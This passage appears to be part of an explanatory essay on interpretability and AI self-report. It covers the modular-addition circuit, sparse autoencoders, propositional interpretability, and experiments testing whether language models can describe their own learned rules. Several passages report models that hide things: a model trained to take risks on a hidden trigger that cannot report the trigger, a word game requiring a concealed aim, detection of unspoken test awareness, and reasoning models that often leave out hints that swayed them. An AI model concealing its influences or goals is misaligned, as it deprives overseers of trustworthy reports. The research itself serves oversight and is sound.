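cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives a score to every possible answer c, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine has its largest value, 1, when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is k(a + b − c)/113 turns. Because 113 is prime and k is between 1 and 112, this is a whole number only if a + b − c is divisible by 113. For 100 + 50, the answer c = 37 gives 150 − 37 = 113, so its score is 1.

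One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 1, the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5, while 38 would score about −2, because most of the five waves are well past their peak one step away. (The real network weights the frequencies somewhat differently.)

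Much of the evidence comes from inspecting the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. A sum of five waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. These are correlations, so the researchers also intervened on the network. They measured the effects by its loss, a penalty that is close to zero when the network gives the right answer a very high probability.

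Replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with the values from the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and caused no additional mistakes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. The loss was already so small that this drop hardly matters in practice, but it suggests that the rest of the scores was mostly noise.

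The last step of the computation uses only ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The loss fell by half when the researchers kept only these directions, and rose to 5.27 when they removed only these. That is worse than guessing at random, since a network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73.

These experiments are the clearest success for the inspection view. They show that the parts of the proposed algorithm are needed and almost sufficient. Some of the evidence comes from the weights alone, and a fact about the weights holds for every input, including those nobody has run. This advantage is small here, because the researchers could run all 12,769 inputs, but it would be enormous for a large model.

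Inspection also revealed the rule at an earlier stage of training than behaviour did. Between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, the network's loss on unseen problems barely changed. But when the researchers removed the five frequencies from copies of the network saved during this period, later copies did steadily worse on the training problems. The network was relying less on memory and more on rotation. The researchers could make this measurement only after training, because they took the five frequencies from the finished network.

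Later work found the circle in other networks, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why training produces it. But researchers have also found different mechanisms for the same task after changing the training settings, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

### Large models and the unexplained remainder

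Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to inspect one layer on one task. In large models, researchers have mostly found parts of rules. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists studies that used patching to examine how models recall facts and continue sequences, and to locate a representation of truth in LLaMA-2.

Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for many representations at once without deciding beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Chalmers discusses one that Anthropic used on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only around 100 were active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it,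 the model kept mentioning the bridge. But even this unit sometimes responded to other bridges. Just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretation, and Claude itself did the interpreting.

The traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 connected such units into causal chains, including the two paths for addition. Even the successful traces were incomplete. They included error terms for whatever the artificial features failed to reproduce, and they did not explain why the model moved information from one word rather than another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short, simple prompts. Understanding the trace of a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours.

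By 2026 Anthropic was inspecting its current models, for instance to detect unspoken awareness of a test in Mythos Preview and to suppress the related representations in Opus 4.6. This is useful evidence about particular states, but much less than the complete rule that Nanda and colleagues recovered. No single figure gives the share of a large model that remains unexplained. Half of the units in Sonnet's autoencoder and the quarter of inputs on which the Haiku traces gave satisfying insight are shares of different things, and neither measures how much of the computation researchers understand.

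What the unexplained part of a network does matters more than its size. In the network for modular addition, the researchers removed everything their algorithm left out and checked that the answers were still right. Nobody can check this for a large model on every input. Even if an analysis accounted for 95% of a model's processing on ordinary requests, the other 5% could include a rule that only rare requests trigger. A defender of inspection can reply that this is an argument for better tools. A causal structure exists whether or not current methods can find it, and researchers can sometimes find all of it, as they did in the small network.

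### Reading beliefs and goals

Developers might not learn what they want to know even from a complete description of a model's mechanisms. Someone who could trace every step by which a model chose a chess move might still not see that it was trying to win. Chalmers proposes that researchers also identify what a system takes to be true and what it aims at, which he calls propositional interpretability. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as that it is hot outside.

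A list of active concepts is not enough to identify a learned rule. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A complete proposition is not enough either, since a model that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has war as a goal.

Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. He includes both momentary judgements, which would be in the activations, and lasting beliefs, which would be in the weights. But such a log would not include the learned rule the program used to arrive at 80%. Chalmers suggests adding the system's reasons and the mechanisms behind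 each attitude, but recording the mechanisms would require finding the rule, which is the original problem.

Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds, and so can believe or want anything, by using these terms in a wider sense. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has the goal of reaching a set value. It is harder to say which internal states count as a belief with a certain content. Chalmers describes two principles that philosophers have offered. Under the first, a state's content depends on what usually causes it, so a state represents cats if it occurs when cats are present. Under the second, the content depends on what the state leads to, such as talking about cats or looking for them. Probes apply the first principle, and patching applies the second. Chalmers notes that neither is widely thought sufficient alone, and that no complete theory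 combines them.

Existing methods provide parts of a log. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) trained probes for names and countries, and another probe that detects which name goes with which country. They could then read propositions from the activations, such as "Greg lives in Italy." The method works only for the kinds of proposition researchers have prepared it for. Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended, but they mostly yield concepts, and it is not clear that they capture goals or probabilities.

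Goals are especially hard to read because researchers train a probe on examples for which they already know the right answer. With Othello, they can look at the board to see whether there is a black piece on e4. To train a probe for a model's goals, they would need cases in which they already knew what the model was aiming at.

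## The model's own report as the evidence for a learned rule

People usually ask when they want to know what someone is aiming at, and they could do the same with a model. Its weights contain whatever rules it follows, and it can describe almost anything in ordinary language. On this view, a model may be able to put its own rules into words, and if it does so badly, developers can train it to do better. Asking also takes seconds, whereas a researcher may need hours to trace one short prompt.

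Haiku's false claim to have carried the one does not refute this view. If the model learned its explanation by imitating people, as Lindsey and colleagues think, nothing in its training rewarded an accurate account of its own method. A defender of self-report can therefore attribute the error to the training and propose changing it.

### The case for asking

Belinda Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, makes the case by comparison with ChatGPT. The main technologies behind ChatGPT were years old when it appeared, but a simple chat window made them useful to the general public. Interpretability tools have also become more powerful, but only specialists can use them, and only for a limited set of questions on models much smaller than commercial ones. Li imagines a doctor who could simply ask a model which factors led it to diagnose a patient with acid reflux. Current models answer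 such questions, but she notes that many studies have found the answers unreliable. She therefore proposes training models until their explanations match what they do.

Li's main argument is that a model has more access to its own computations than a second model trained to explain it. The second model receives only the activations that researchers pass to it, and it must learn to translate them. The first model has all its own computations available, along with the machinery it already uses to produce language. It should therefore need fewer examples to learn to explain itself, and Li cites early results in which this was so. She also expects that a model trained on several kinds of self-explanation could combine them to answer questions it wasn't trained on. This would help most when there are too many cases for outsiders to analyse, or when the cases are too complex.

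The argument from access is plausible but not decisive. A network can contain a state that has no route to what the network says about itself, as Haiku's two paths seem to show. Li's definition of introspection does not settle the matter either. She requires a model's explanations to be accurate, grounded, and better than another model could give with the same resources. Introspective methods therefore beat outside ones by definition, but where any model meets this standard is still an empirical question.

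Li also wants explanations to influence behaviour, so that a model trained to say it ignores a user's suggestions would come to ignore them. This could make models more predictable, but training on reports would then change the rule, making it harder to find out what rule the model had before.

Li lists a practical version of this among the open problems. Once training has changed a model, the explanations that were correct at the start may be wrong, and someone has to produce new ones. Another problem is that a model could give many explanations without consulting anything inside itself. For example, anyone can see that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of". Researchers don't yet know whether training on explanations harms a model's other abilities, whether skill at one kind of explanation carries over to another, or what happens in the network when it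 explains itself. They also have to decide how detailed an explanation to ask for, since naming the exact neuron is useless to most people and a more general answer leaves something out. She does not expect self-report to replace reverse-engineering, which would still supply many of the correct answers for training and checking.

### Predicting one's own output

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models have information about themselves that other models lack. They asked each model about an output it had not produced. A typical question was what the second character of its output would be if someone asked it to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They asked for a property of the output because a model asked for the output itself could just continue the sentence. The model had to answer without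 writing out any reasoning, and they then checked its answer by running it on the plain prompt.

Before fine-tuning, the models answered questions about their own behaviour roughly as accurately as if they had always given the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 such questions and tested it on sets of prompts that were not in its training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

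The main comparison used a second model trained on the first one's behaviour, with the same number and mix of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more training data did not close the gap. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

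The predictions also reflected how often a model would give each answer. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. The training data included only each model's most likely answer, so it gave no direct information about these frequencies. On one such task, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it was trained on its own behaviour, while a different model trained on Llama's behaviour had an error of 21.3.

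In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself in the data. This also changed its answers to other prompts. For the answers that had changed, its predictions of what it would say matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old answer 21.7% of the time.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models with different training data or learning tendencies might show such an advantage without any introspection. Even if the advantage does come from introspection, the model need not know a rule. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with some layers working out what it would write and later layers computing the property of that output. Such a model could predict its answer without being able to explain it, much as a speaker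 can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the grammar.

Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed when the output was long, such as when they were asked to name the main character of a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would give in to influences such as the question "Are you sure?", which matters more to users. Llama's predictions were 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o's were 76.5% accurate. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use, because anyone can run the prompt to see the output.

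### Describing a policy learned from examples

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues asked models about something closer to a rule. They fine-tuned the models on choices that followed a policy, without stating the policy. In one experiment, the training answers always took the risky option, such as a 50% chance of a large reward instead of a smaller certain one, and nothing labeled it as risky. Lindsey recounts that when the researchers asked the model to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model they trained on insecure code could say that its code was insecure. In a third experiment, the model played a game where it had to get a user to say a certain word, such as "ring", without saying the word or revealing its aim.

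Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments on open models, training only a very small set of added weights in one layer. All the answers about risk correctly described the trained behaviour, as did 85% of those about code. For the game, the figures were 66% with "ring" as the target word and 56% with "spring". Many of the questions were easy because they offered the right description, for example by asking whether the model writes secure or insecure code.

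Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the cause of such self-descriptions in Gemma 3 12B, another open model. They found that fine-tuning on risky or safe choices pushed the activations along nearly the same direction whatever the text, even in a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. When they instead trained only a single vector (a fixed list of numbers) to add to the activations, the model again described its tendency correctly. For a model trained to choose safely, the words closest to the direction included "cautious" and "lowering". They hypothesize that the model already had a general representation of risk or safety, which many of its circuits use, and that fine-tuning strengthened it.

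Lindsey takes this as a sign that models know their tendencies partly by introspection. A less demanding interpretation is that a vector activating the concept of risk could make a model more likely both to choose risky options and to call itself "risky", without the model detecting anything about how it chooses. The effect is at least specific to the trained behaviour. When Bozoukov and colleagues added vectors from the risk experiment and asked about code, only about a fifth of the answers counted as self-aware, and about a tenth did in the reverse test.

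More recent work suggests that a model's choices and its self-descriptions are often controlled separately inside the model. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added directions to the activations of four small open models. They then measured the models' questionnaire answers and their choices in two games, where turning over more cards or pumping a balloon further brings a larger reward and a greater risk of losing it. Directions derived from descriptions of personality, including descriptions of people who take risks, clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed the choices in none of 40. Directions derived from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests and had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers. By combining one direction of each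 type, they could usually make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse.

A model's opinion of its attitude to risk may therefore depend on different internal states than its choices do. But the directions derived from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so they may represent something narrower than an attitude to risk, such as a tendency to turn over more cards. A model's answers to a questionnaire about adventurousness would not necessarily reflect that tendency.

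Self-description also seems harder when the behaviour is conditional. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Gemma learned this almost perfectly, but it could not report that it had a trigger, and it did worse on questions about the trigger than before the training. Betley and colleagues had better results with a similar task. If the failure is common, self-report would be weakest for rules that only rare inputs trigger, and behavioural tests are also most likely to miss those rules.

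### Random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models for numbers instead of a general description. Theirs was the original version of the experiment with invented characters that Atkinson and colleagues later ran on open models. One of the 100 characters, Macbeth, is shopping for a condo. For each character, the researchers drew five preference weights, one per attribute, at random between −100 and 100, and the character always chooses the option with the higher score:

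score = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

Here wᵢ is the preference weight for an attribute and oᵢ is the option's value on it, rescaled so that all attributes are comparable. Suppose Macbeth's preference weight is 80 for ceiling height and −50 for floor area, and two condos are otherwise equal. The first has rescaled values of 0.9 and 0.8, so its score is 72 − 40 = 32. The second has values of 0.4 and 0.3, so its score is 32 − 15 = 17. Macbeth chooses the first, even though he prefers less floor area and it has more.

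The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The preference weights never appeared in the data. The models then made new choices for each character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate which weights best predicted them. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o mini, so both models had largely learned the preferences.

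In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to state how heavily they weighed each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the weights estimated from the models' choices at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o mini. Squaring these correlations shows that the reports account for about 29% and 25% of the variation in the estimated weights. The reports were informative but far less precise than the choices.

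Random preferences matter because a model could otherwise succeed by common sense. Most people like high ceilings, so it could guess that Macbeth does too. When the preferences are random, he is just as likely to want low ceilings, so such guesses are wrong half the time. But fine-tuning might have left some of the model's original, more ordinary preferences in place, and a common-sense guess could match those. To check for this, the researchers asked the original models the same questions. The original models' answers had almost no correlation with the fine-tuned models' preferences (.10 for GPT-4o and −.01 for GPT-4o mini).

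Asking the question in a separate conversation rules out another shortcut. If fifty of Macbeth's choices appeared above the question, the model could infer his preferences from them. A new conversation contains none of his choices, and the prompt also instructed the model not to state its decision. Any information the model had about his condo preferences therefore had to come from what fine-tuning had changed in the network.

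Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to .74 for GPT-4o and .75 for GPT-4o mini. Plunkett and colleagues cite about .80 as the highest correlation found between people's stated and actual preference weights.

The training also made the models' reports more accurate for preferences that the researchers had not trained into them. The researchers had the models make choices for 100 new characters, such as picking a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean, so the choices depended on the models' existing assumptions about what each character would like. After this training, the correlation between reports and choices rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o mini.

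This is encouraging, because developers mostly want to know about rules that nobody deliberately instilled. But unlike random preferences, a model's ideas about Valjean's breakfast presumably come from common sense. Its report may too, in which case the two would agree without either depending on the other. Atkinson and colleagues suggest this explanation for the moderately accurate reports that their models gave before any fine-tuning on preferences. Training may have taught GPT-4o to express such ideas better as numbers. The training has also been shown to carry over only to other choices with five attributes, because the researchers did not test a different kind of process.

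### Stored facts about oneself

Fine-tuning a model on Macbeth's choices could alter the process it uses to choose condos, and it could separately store a fact, such as that Macbeth likes high ceilings. When someone asks about Macbeth, the model might recall that fact as it recalls that Paris is the capital of France, without monitoring the process that chooses.

Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe the general problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. An intervention meant to change an internal state may also change the model's report by a route that bypasses that state. They imagine a risk-seeking model that suddenly stops being risk-seeking. If its report came from a stored fact, it would still call itself risk-seeking. The researchers who ran the experiments acknowledge this possibility. Betley and colleagues wrote that the match between reports and behaviour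 might reflect "two different effects of the same training data". Plunkett and colleagues say that instilling the preferences may also have instilled a disposition to report them without introspection.

The controls against guessing show that the information came from fine-tuning, but not how the model accesses it when it answers. The delay that Atkinson and colleagues observed between learning the preferences and reporting them accurately does not show this either, since a stored fact might also take longer to form. A direct test of grounding would have to change only the process that makes the decision, and fine-tuning is not precise enough to do that.

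The objection applies less to the experiments of Binder and colleagues. After GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, the model could hardly have stored a fact about the second character of its answer to every new prompt, so it more likely worked out the character when asked. But it was reporting an output, while the models of Plunkett and colleagues reported something more like a rule, and may have been recalling it. These experiments therefore give evidence that some reports depend on a process while it runs, and that some reports of rules are accurate, but they do not show both in the same report.

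For some purposes a stored fact would be enough. Someone choosing a model to give financial advice would want to know whether it favours risk, however the model comes to report this. But later training might change the behaviour without changing the stored fact. Morris and Plunkett add that training cannot provide a fact for every situation a model might meet, whereas a report that depends on the process could remain accurate in unfamiliar situations.

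### The rules these experiments cover

The rules that Betley and colleagues and Plunkett and colleagues trained into their models were simple and easy to name. "Risk-seeking" is a common expression, and Macbeth's preferences are five numbers. The prompt listed the five attributes, so the model did not have to work out which features of a condo affected its choice. Because the researchers had chosen the rules, they knew what a correct report would be.

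The preference weights also summarise the model's choices. Logistic regression finds the weights that best fit those choices, but the network might produce them without computing a weighted sum. In Quine's terms, an accurate report of the weights describes a rule that fits the model's behaviour, which may or may not be a rule that guides it.

Haiku's way of adding is a much harder case because ordinary training produced it, it has several steps, and no common phrase describes it. The researchers could tell Haiku's explanation was wrong only because they had traced the computation. Li thinks people may need a new vocabulary before models can teach them concepts of this kind.

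None of these studies shows whether a model would accurately report a goal that its training had rewarded it for hiding. The word game comes closest, since the model wins only if the user doesn't realise what it is doing. In Bozoukov and colleagues' experiments, reports about the game were less accurate than those about risk or code, although the game is also more complicated.

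## The case that self-reports are inferences anyone could make

People sometimes explain their own behaviour by naming a cause that had nothing to do with it, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson pointed out in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites their paper as evidence that people often confabulate. A shopper might say she chose a jacket for its cut when she actually chose it because it was nearest the door. A friend could have given the same explanation without asking her, since both know why people usually choose jackets.

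The philosopher Peter Carruthers sets out a more general view in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). As Singh and colleagues summarise it, people learn about their own minds through the same kind of inference they use on other people. Someone who infers from a friend's short replies that he is annoyed can also infer from her own short replies that she is annoyed, and she may well be right.

A sceptic can apply this to language models. Their training text contains many descriptions of how people think and decide, and a good deal about language models too. A model can use this text to produce an apt description of itself without consulting anything inside itself, and a different model given the same conversation could write the same description. On this view, a self-report deserves as much weight as the same statement from a well-read stranger. This would explain why self-reports are sometimes right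 and sometimes wrong. Haiku's claim that it carried the one is what a stranger would have guessed, and it appears to be wrong because Haiku does not add as people do.

Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan give an example of such imitation in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model described six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Parts of the account could be true on a charitable reading, since the rhymes in the first two lines did influence the later ones. But Comșa and Shanahan think the model was most likely imitating the way people talk about writing.

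### A model that guesses its own temperature

Comșa and Shanahan do accept another kind of self-report as introspection. Their example is about a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Before picking the next token, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, these stay the same at T = 1, become 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and become 67% and 33% at T = 2. Text written at a high temperature is therefore more surprising.

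The model can't have learned its temperature in training, because the developer can choose a new value for each conversation. When the researchers asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH".

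These answers about temperature meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection, because they are accurate and the temperature helped to cause them. The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model inferred the temperature from that style. Comșa and Shanahan present this as an illustration of the concept and say that the model's judgement was not always right. Lindsey's stricter definition would exclude these answers, because the temperature affected them only through text the model had already written.

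Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object with an analogy in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. If he then correctly says that he has a fever, his temperature has helped to cause an accurate report, but few people would call this introspection, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

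They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The definition limits the outsider's computation because an outsider with unlimited resources could copy the whole network and run it. A model's report would count if an outsider could find the same information only by using a probe that takes more computation. It would not count if the model merely read its own sentence, since an outsider can read the sentence with just as little computation.

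To test this, Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Every model nearly always called its temperature high after writing a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting.

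They then compared each model's judgement of itself with other models' judgements of the same sentences, using only the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. The models were no better at judging themselves than at judging each other, and none did better than chance. This also counts against the original example, because even the weaker definition requires an accurate report.

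A model could in principle have had an advantage in judging its own temperature. It computes its own probability for every token, so it could detect that the text contains many tokens to which it had assigned a low probability, which is a sign of a high temperature. Another model would assign somewhat different probabilities, so its evidence would be less exact. The four models did not seem to use their own probabilities this way, at least when asked in this way.

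Comșa and Shanahan's definition tests whether a report is connected to the state it describes, whereas Song and colleagues' stricter definition tests whether asking the model gives developers anything they could not get as easily elsewhere. Under theirs, a report could stop being introspective because someone invented an easier way to probe the model, even though nothing in the model had changed. Their definition is therefore best understood as a test of how useful self-reports are to an outsider.

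### Grammar and nearly identical models

Binder and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Llama, but each model's advantage may have come only from differences between the two. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* addresses this by comparing 21 open models, including some that differ only in the random seed used in training.

The researchers measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. The direct way uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". For sentences S₁ and S₂, the model's preference is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P is the probability the model gives to the whole sentence. The other way is to ask the model which sentence is better English and measure how strongly it favours each answer. If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match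 another model's, even when the two models are almost the same.

The models did well on both measures, so they had understood the questions. But on the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between answers and probabilities never rose above 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better, as one would expect, but they matched its own no better than that similarity would predict. With similarity held constant, the correlation was about 0.05 higher for unrelated models than for a model paired with itself.

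In a second experiment, the researchers asked models which of two words better continues a text. The texts included passages from Wikipedia and recent news, nonsense sentences, and random strings of words. Two models may agree about a news article because they both know English. Nonsense has no right answer, so a model's preference in a random string is more peculiar to itself, which would make introspection easier to detect. The researchers again found no advantage.

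This is strong evidence that answers about grammar are a poor guide to the probabilities a model uses when it writes. It is weaker evidence about self-report in general, because "Is this sentence grammatical?" is a question about English, not about the model, so a model that answered from what it had read about English would be answering correctly. The researchers note that larger, closed models might do better and that, unlike Binder and colleagues, they did no fine-tuning.

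### Labels taken from the activations

Some experiments ask models about their activations more directly. Singh and colleagues argue that these experiments show introspection in a strong sense only if they meet two conditions. One is privileged access, meaning nobody could work out the right report from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, meaning the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess".

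They do not count privileged access alone as introspection, because everything a language model does depends on its activations. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody would call that introspection. They also imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. Its reports might be very reliable, but the rule would not represent the activations as its own. Progress in a similar dispute, over whether animals monitor their own uncertainty, required evidence from brains as well as behaviour.

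They first re-examined a study by Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025), which used short descriptions of actions, some of them morally wrong. Ji-An's team trained a probe to distinguish the wrong actions from the others using a model's activations, then gave each sentence one of two labels based on the probe's reading. They showed the model examples of labeled sentences and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, and the team took this as a sign that it could monitor its activations.

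The labels largely follow the moral content of the sentences, so a model could do well by learning only that one label goes with bad behaviour. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the moral labels at random before training the probe. The resulting probe still reads a definite direction in the activations, so its output still describes the model's internal state, but it no longer corresponds to anything obvious in the text. With these labels, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

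In another version of the original study, the labels came from the directions in which the activations vary most, found without using any moral labels. For this version, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers the network assigns to the words before any layer processes them. The classifier had no access to the later activations that produced the labels, yet it predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

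Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with conflicts between beliefs. They gave models evidence that contradicted facts the models had learned, for instance evidence that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the activations favoured the learned answer and the contradicting one, sorted the measurements for each answer into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group after seeing 30 examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the learned answer and 54% of the time about the contradicting one. A classifier that received only the initial numbers for "France" and "Rome", and nothing to show that there was a conflict, scored 50% and 55%. Gemma 3 27B scored 48% and 42%, and the corresponding classifier scored 57% and 50%.

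Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier picks up simple properties such as how common a name is. The comparison shows that the model could have succeeded without monitoring its own activations, which undermines the original inference. It does not prove that the model relied on the same properties, because the classifier's training set could contain up to 450 examples, while the model had only 30.

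The control with shuffled labels is also limited, because a direction found from random labels probably plays no part in anything the network does, and a person could not report an arbitrary combination of her neurons either. A meaningful state usually has some connection with the text that lets outsiders guess it, but the model may have no use for representing a state without one. Plunkett and colleagues' random preferences avoid this dilemma, as Singh and colleagues accept, though the objection about stored facts still applies to those preferences.

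### Neurofeedback

A direct test of privileged access would hold the text constant and vary only the activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from experiments on people. In one kind of neurofeedback, a person lies in a brain scanner and tries to enlarge a circle on a screen. The circle's size depends on a pattern of brain activity, but nobody tells the person which one. With practice, people can learn to produce the pattern.

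Ji-An and colleagues had also reported that models can control their activations in this way. But they showed the model labelled sentences and asked it to write one like them, so it could succeed by writing about kindness. Aoki and colleagues instead told the model to repeat one fixed sentence and maximise a score that they did not explain. After each repetition, a probe used the activations to estimate the probability p that the sentence was, for example, positive in tone. The score was 100p rounded down in one condition, 100 minus that number in a second, and random in a third. An outsider who saw only the conversation could not tell what the score measured.

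The experiment used four open models and 50 rounds per sentence, with sentences about feelings, morality and facts. If a model could control the relevant state, its activations should have become more positive when positivity raised the score and less positive when positivity lowered it. For the sentences about feelings, the activations generally became more positive in all three conditions, including the random one.

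The researchers also compared the first two conditions at the end of the session, using both the probe and the model's own judgement of the sentence. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction, far more than chance would normally produce. But the effects were all small and very uneven. Qwen3-8B showed such a difference in 19 of its 30 comparisons, while the larger Qwen3-32B did in only 6 of 30. Some of the differences could also come from the scores themselves, because a score is text and a high number may read like praise.

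The experiment tests whether a model can control a state, which is harder than reporting it. A person may know she is anxious but be unable to calm down. Aoki and colleagues say that success would be evidence of privileged access, but that failure would not rule it out.

### Hints that models do not mention

Nisbett and Wilson's point was about the causes of behaviour, and researchers can test whether models report such causes by introducing one themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning includes this influence. In the best-known study of this kind, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me*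 (2026).

Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Three of the hints were claims that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that someone had got it from the answer key without permission. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and did not depend much on the model's size.

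How often the models mentioned a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They admitted using the stolen answer 79.4% of the time, but mentioned their supposed earlier choice only 35.5% of the time. Young also cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So a model that usually mentions one kind of influence may rarely mention another.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers ask and count. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in the earlier one. Young suggests that his hints may have been more explicit, his judge may have counted more responses as acknowledgements, or the model may have changed in the meantime. Within his study, two classification methods gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

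A rough keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this as suppression. But the prompt told the models to select an answer, not to list their influences, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

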